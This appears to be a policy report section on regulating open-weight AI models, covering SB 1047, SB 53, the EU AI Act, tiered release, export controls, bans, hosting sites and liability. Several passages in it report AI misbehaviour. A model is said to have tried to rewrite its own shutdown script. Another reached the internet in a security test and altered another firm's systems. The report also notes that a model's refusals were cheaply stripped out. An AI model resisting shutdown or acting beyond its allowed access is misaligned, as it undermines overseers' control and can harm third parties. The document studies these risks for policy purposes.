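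Monitoring places almost no burden on honest users, but it protects people only if somebody can act on the results. CAISI now does much of the monitoring, and its tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are the kind of evidence NTIA had in mind. But no American law attaches any consequence to a bad result. When President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he ended the requirement that leading developers report their safety tests. Cheung and Wang (2026) conclude in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Washington has no legal tool for controlling published weights. Test results can also come after a model's release, as when CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 twenty days after the weights had appeared on Hugging Face.

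In 2026 the Trump administration started a voluntary safety review for new models and disclosed very little about it. According to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), the review apparently excludes open-weight models, partly because Nvidia and an association of smaller technology companies campaigned for openness. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, finds the exemption illogical. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another firm's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and that alone would apparently exempt it from review.

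Defenders of the exemption often argue that reviewing an open-weight model is pointless because anyone can strip out the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy replies that people can also get round the safeguards of closed models, by distillation or fine-tuning. A stronger reply is that a review doesn't have to rely on the safeguards lasting, because reviewers can test a copy with them removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If that copy is too dangerous, the developer can keep the weights private.

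### Compulsory tests and licences

California came closest to enacting a strict American law. Its bill SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut down the copies they controlled, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as a biological weapon causing mass deaths or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage.

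The bill also made the original developer responsible for altered copies, unless someone else had spent at least $10 million training them further. Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's refusals for about $4,400, so under such a rule the original developer would be responsible for almost every uncensored variant. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) argues that broad duties of this kind implicitly favour closed models, because the developer of a downloaded model can't see or control what people do with it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

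A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on their tests when they release a model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. It also protects employees who raise concerns. A developer that does all this may still publish its model's weights. The state will probably learn less about incidents involving open-weight models than closed ones, because developers seldom hear of an incident when they can't see how people use their model.

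The European Union's AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some of the paperwork that other general-purpose models require, but the exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that figure. Whether or not they publish the weights, providers of these models must run tests that include simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

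De Gregorio complained in May 2025 that it was unclear what counted as open-source under the Act. A strict reading that required public training data would have excluded Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek, while a loose one might have let risky models escape scrutiny. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 partly settled the question. They don't require public training data, but they exclude licences that prohibit commercial use or limit the number of users, as Meta's Llama licence does. The definition matters little for the most capable models, because the exemption doesn't apply to them.

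The Act applies whenever a provider makes a model available in the EU, and De Gregorio counts an upload to Hugging Face as an example. A Chinese company that ignores the Act has much more to lose if it does business in Europe. The Commission can also demand that a provider withdraw or recall a model, but once the weights are published, this would only stop further downloads from the provider.

The table compares these laws with two export rules.

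| Rule | Models it covers | What it means for open weights | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Over 10^26 training operations and $100 million | Reasonable care against catastrophic misuse, including misuse of altered copies | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations; fullest duties if the developer earns over $500 million a year | Safety framework, test reports, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
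| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Tests, risk reduction, incident reports | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| US export rule | Closed models over 10^26 operations | None | Withdrawn, May 2025 |
| China's draft export catalogue | Over 10^26 operations, over 2 trillion weights, or among the world's ten most capable | Registration, then a nearly automatic licence | Draft; comments closed 15 November 2026 |

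All five rules use the amount of computing used in training as a rough measure of danger, because officials can check it before anyone tests the model. Engineers estimate it by multiplying the number of weights the model uses for each token by the number of tokens in its training data, then by six. Many recent models use only a small part of their weights for each token. A model that uses 40 billion weights per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 7 × 10^24 operations, which is below the European threshold and less than a tenth of the Californian one. Such a model could still be good at hacking. Computing thresholds therefore spare small developers, as the legislators intended, but also miss dangerous models that were trained efficiently. De Gregorio would let regulators adjust the thresholds when tests show a model is more or less dangerous than its size suggests.

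A licence would be stricter than any of these duties because developers could not publish a model above the threshold until an official approved it. It would completely prevent law-abiding domestic companies from releasing unapproved models but would hardly restrain foreign ones. It would also burden legitimate users the most, since universities and start-ups that rely on new open models would have to wait for the decision. A government could reduce that burden by requiring a licence only when tests show that a model has a specific dangerous ability, such as writing reliable exploits.

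### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues propose a less drastic restriction than a licence for everything. They want the openness of an advanced model to depend on demonstrated safety rather than ideology, precedent or commercial pressure. A company that could not yet show its model was safe would offer more limited access.

One proposal divides the work among three groups. Developers, investors and open-source communities would decide what to build and how to distribute it. Government AI institutes and independent specialists would test the models and define the thresholds. Governments and security agencies would turn those thresholds into policy and prepare society for misuse. In mid-2025 no common standard covered this work, so one company could publish a model that another would have considered too dangerous to release. Meta had published its Llama 4 models without any public assessment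 against its own safety framework.

Özcan and colleagues would apply the scheme only to advanced models. Among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face, some were about 400 times as large as others, so testing them all in the same way makes no sense. Özcan and colleagues also put little trust in licence terms. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers reportedly used Llama anyway.

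A tiered release would probably begin with a hosted service, then give security companies and approved researchers deeper access, and make the weights public last. Each stage can produce evidence for the next. Requests to the hosted service show what people try to do with the model, and outside specialists can attack an altered copy on the developer's machines. Letting approved people download the weights is riskier, because any of them could leak the file. De Gregorio suggests publishing the main part of a model and restricting only the components most useful for attacks, but concedes that this is technically hard.

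The stages must also last long enough to be useful. In the earlier example of 1,000 hospitals installing a repair at an even rate over 60 days, Z.ai's two-week delay would have protected 233. Protecting 900 would have required a 54-day delay. A sensible rule would therefore tie publication to the progress of repairs rather than to a fixed date. Established companies and universities would lose little, but a student or a small foreign laboratory might spend the whole period without access.

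### The November 2026 framework

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and Z.ai, is the most detailed plan of this kind, and Z.ai itself publishes frontier models. Tse and colleagues started from an earlier framework for AI in general and asked at each stage which precautions depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Customer identity checks, request filters and monitoring all do, so the new framework puts more weight on what happens before release and on what other organisations can do afterwards.

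A developer judges a model on four things:

- **Deployment environment:** where and under what supervision people will use it. For open weights this could be anywhere.
- **Threat source:** who might misuse it.
- **Enabling capability:** what a well-funded attacker could get it to do after further training.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand the resulting harm.

The first three determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth determines how much is acceptable. An AI model that helps design a pathogen might therefore pass only once every DNA supplier screens its orders.

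Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user: ordinary people who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams that can retrain a model, and organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. A professional team can share an altered copy with everyone else, so a developer can't assume a model is safe just because most users lack the skill to alter it. They also call for new tests whenever the training data, methods, tools or form of release change.

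The results put a model in a green, yellow or red zone. The yellow zone, for risks tolerable only with extra precautions, is the difficult one. The usual precautions would be filters and monitoring, but the developer can't enforce them once the weights are public, and so can only postpone the release or give access to fewer people. A yellow model can properly become green only if the developer removes the dangerous ability, defences improve, or equally capable models become public anyway; better refusal training would not be enough.

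Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as a practical example because security partners evaluated it before Z.ai published the weights. They don't say which zone it belonged to. The model's later attacks on Firefox suggest that it was at least yellow when it was released, and two weeks gave defences little time to improve. If a developer discovers after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, the framework offers only responses by hosting sites, other companies and governments.

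The framework covers misuse and accidents but not loss of control, the danger that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes this danger worse. Yet in Concordia AI's own test, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script much more often without the provider's filters. The framework is also voluntary. It sets out what companies should test, but nobody checks the results, and it doesn't specify who is responsible when somebody alters a published model to do harm.

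### American export controls

Export controls let a government decide who abroad may receive a technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models overseas. It exempted published weights, because American export law generally doesn't cover information that anyone can obtain. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, two days before companies had to comply, and hasn't replaced it.

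The exemption for published information defeats the purpose of the controls if the government is worried about public weights. A company would have needed a licence to send a closed model to one foreign customer, but could have published the same model worldwide without one. Removing the exemption would create legal problems, because courts in the 1990s encryption cases came close to treating such controls as unconstitutional limits on speech.

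American export law also barely covers models that Chinese companies publish. The Commerce Department can separately restrict foreign technology that threatens national security, and in 2024 it used that power to ban the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software. It might use the same power to stop American businesses from using a Chinese model. According to Cheung and Wang, by July 2026 officials in Washington were discussing bans by country of origin and labels showing customers where a model came from. A criminal could still download the model under either measure.

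Just Security, an American law and policy journal, published an argument that export controls on open models would be porous, and that governments should decide how each model is released based on its risks. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, is more hopeful and thinks controls can still work after publication, "but only at the right chokepoints".

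Chip controls can slow down companies that publish frontier models, because training one takes a great many advanced chips. But GLM-5.2 can run on eight, too few for any customs service to track, so these controls can delay the next release but do almost nothing about models already published. Governments can also restrict unpublished weights. Requiring a licence for closed models, combined with better security, makes it harder for a foreign state to acquire them. Under both kinds of control, legitimate foreign customers face higher prices, paperwork and the risk of losing access.

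### China's proposal of October 2026

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so Chinese controls would affect their spread far more than American ones. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of restricted and prohibited exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that one stated purpose was preventing misuse, including by systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities.

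Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft covers the transfer of the technology itself, and companies had to start registering certain transfers immediately, without waiting for the final version. The fullest explanation came on 22 October from 玉渊谭天, in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*. The account, known in English as Yuyuan Tantian, is run by the state broadcaster CCTV. It describes three targets:

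- **Data:** a ban on exporting models trained on what China classifies as core data, and restrictions on models trained on important data, whatever their size.
- **Sensitive uses:** a ban on exporting capable AI agents built mainly for defence, government or critical infrastructure.
- **Computing:** restrictions on technology for designing AI chips and connecting them in large clusters.

Open-source releases would get an automatic licence almost as soon as the company declared them. The rules would not cover technology that is already public. Yuyuan Tantian added that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, then released models as open source and licensed them abroad. Neither company immediately confirmed this (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*). The consultation closed on 15 November, and by early December there was no public sign of a final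 version of the rules.

The draft would cover some models because of their size and others because of their ability. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, exceeds the 2 trillion limit. GLM-5.3 is better at writing exploits but has only 753 billion weights, so it would be covered only if it ranked among the ten most capable models or counted as a restricted hacking technology. But if the licence is automatic in either case, the difference hardly matters for safety.

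For now, the proposal gives Beijing information and a convenient way to stop a release later. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) likewise argues that officials are making clear they can cut off the supply, though they are not doing so yet. A cutoff would hurt the foreign start-ups and research institutes that have come to depend on Chinese models. A Chinese developer would find the rule hard to evade because its staff, offices and investors are within the government's reach and registration comes before publication.

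Whether Beijing will use this power depends on how it weighs the benefits of openness. Cheung and Wang think open weights partly make up for China's shortage of computing power, help its chip makers adapt their products to leading models, and win China friends in developing countries. Open weights also let Chinese banks and the military run models offline without a foreign supplier. Webster infers from the continued releases that officials did not consider Kimi K3 or its predecessors an unacceptable risk. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might change their minds, but doubts that fear of dissidents would, since the state already watches the Chinese internet closely.

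Chinese experts have suggested stricter rules. Chen Bing of Nankai University told a roundtable at the Supreme People's Court in May that basic models should need only a filing with the regulator, frontier models should face a security assessment and real export controls, and the most sensitive models should in principle stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, would ban publishing the weights of any model that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Neither proposal is law, and official guidance has been less strict. The second version of China's AI safety framework, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as the country's first authoritative discussion of the risks of open weights, relies on developers and open-source communities to agree on rules and warn users.

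### Whether a ban could reach published weights

If a government banned a dangerous model after publication, it would have to enforce the ban against people who already had the file. The technology reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, thinks this is hopeless: "Once weights are published, they are shared globally in minutes." An American ban would affect only legitimate companies and researchers, while attackers abroad kept downloading.

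The largest models take longer than "minutes" to download. At one byte per weight, GLM-5.3 is about 750 gigabytes, which takes about an hour and 40 minutes to download at one gigabit per second. Even so, no regulator is likely to act within a day.

MacCarthy compares Peng's argument to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. He replies that gun bans have greatly improved public safety anyway, and that governments also outlaw copyright infringement and child pornography, although some people still break those laws. Most people would need a hosting site such as Hugging Face or a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft to use a banned model, and American law can reach both. A ban would drive the model underground, where ordinary people and businesses wouldn't want it. He calls a general ban on open-weight models "a terrible idea" and would prohibit only those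 that fail a safety assessment.

The comparison with guns is weak because a smuggled file, unlike a smuggled gun, can be copied without limit. Illegal images are a closer comparison, and the evidence on them is mixed. The law keeps them off mainstream websites, but the Internet Watch Foundation found 202 custom models for making such images on a single dark-web forum. MacCarthy also overlooks people who don't need a large platform. LLaMA spread through file-sharing networks in 2023, and a gang that owns eight suitable chips doesn't need a cloud company.

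Each side is right about some of the people who would misuse a model. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, and banning the model from the main platforms stops the 9,000 who are least skilled and determined. If all 10,000 wanted to commit fraud and were equally successful, the ban would prevent 90% of the harm. Suppose instead that they wanted to cause a catastrophe, and that each of the 9,000 had a one in 10 million chance of succeeding, while each of the other 1,000 had a one in 100,000 chance. The ban would then reduce the expected number of catastrophes by only about 8%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a ban can be worthwhile even though it doesn't replace a careful decision about whether to publish the model.

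MacCarthy acknowledges that the main gap is companies and customers outside American jurisdiction, and he wants to close it by working with China. He thinks the United States would have more bargaining power if it made every model, foreign or domestic, meet its safety requirements before entering the American market. The two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents in September 2026. Nearly all developers of frontier open-weight models are in these two countries, so an agreement between them could cover most future releases, which neither government could do alone. It would not affect models people have already downloaded.

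### Hosting sites and cloud companies

Hosting sites can remove a dangerous model, refuse to host altered copies and ask people to identify themselves before downloading. Hugging Face's rules already prohibit some models. The easiest method is to block exact copies of a banned file, but compressing the model or changing a single weight produces a file that no longer matches. Tse and colleagues note that descriptions of altered models often omit the original's restrictions. A site could trace which models derive from others, but it would occasionally remove a harmless one. Identity checks would mainly burden users in places where people have good reasons to stay anonymous, and anyone who passed the check could share the file.

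Cloud companies have more information, because they know who pays for the chips and can see unusual activity. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could be used for cyberattacks. It never adopted the proposal. A rule about training would have missed most attackers anyway, because an attacker with a downloaded model only has to run it. A $17 charge for an exploit-writing task would not stand out from other small bills.

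Identity checks would be more useful, since investigators could find out afterwards who had rented the machines. Criminals could get round them with stolen accounts, hijacked computers, their own hardware or a provider in another country. The burden on honest customers is modest if only those who rent several advanced chips have to identify themselves. It would be much heavier if providers had to read customers' requests to look for misuse, because privacy is one of the main reasons for running an open-weight model.

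### Liability

A government could also let victims sue whoever released the model. This would give developers a financial reason to be careful without requiring officials to approve anything in advance. As a compromise, De Gregorio suggests giving legal protection or tax credits to developers who test properly, describe known dangers and follow agreed release procedures.

Under European law, a company that changes a model enough to significantly alter its abilities or risks becomes the provider of the new version and takes on the legal duties. This is reasonable for businesses, but the person who uploads an uncensored variant is often anonymous, and removing refusals is a small change when measured by effort.

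Liability law, however it is written, can't make a developer pay for a catastrophe beyond what the developer owns. If a release has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, its expected cost to society is $1 billion. A developer with $2 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $20 million. Compulsory insurance would narrow the difference, but insurers would have to price an event that has never happened. Small open-source groups probably couldn't afford the premiums and would stop publishing.

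### Defences that do not depend on the model

Governments can also make attacks harder, whatever tool the attacker uses, by requiring screening of DNA orders, speeding up software updates and protecting hospitals better. De Gregorio wants governments and companies to quickly share information about AI-assisted attacks and to pay for AI that detects intruders, although such systems raise false alarms and attackers can learn to fool them.

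These measures don't restrict legitimate users of open models. But DNA suppliers, software companies and hospitals have to pay for them, even though they had no say in whether the developer published the weights. Voluntary schemes leave the weakest targets exposed, because attackers would look for the supplier that doesn't screen or the clinic that hasn't updated its software. Tse and colleagues add that open models can help defenders prepare, but reduce the overall danger only if defences improve faster than the models attackers can download.
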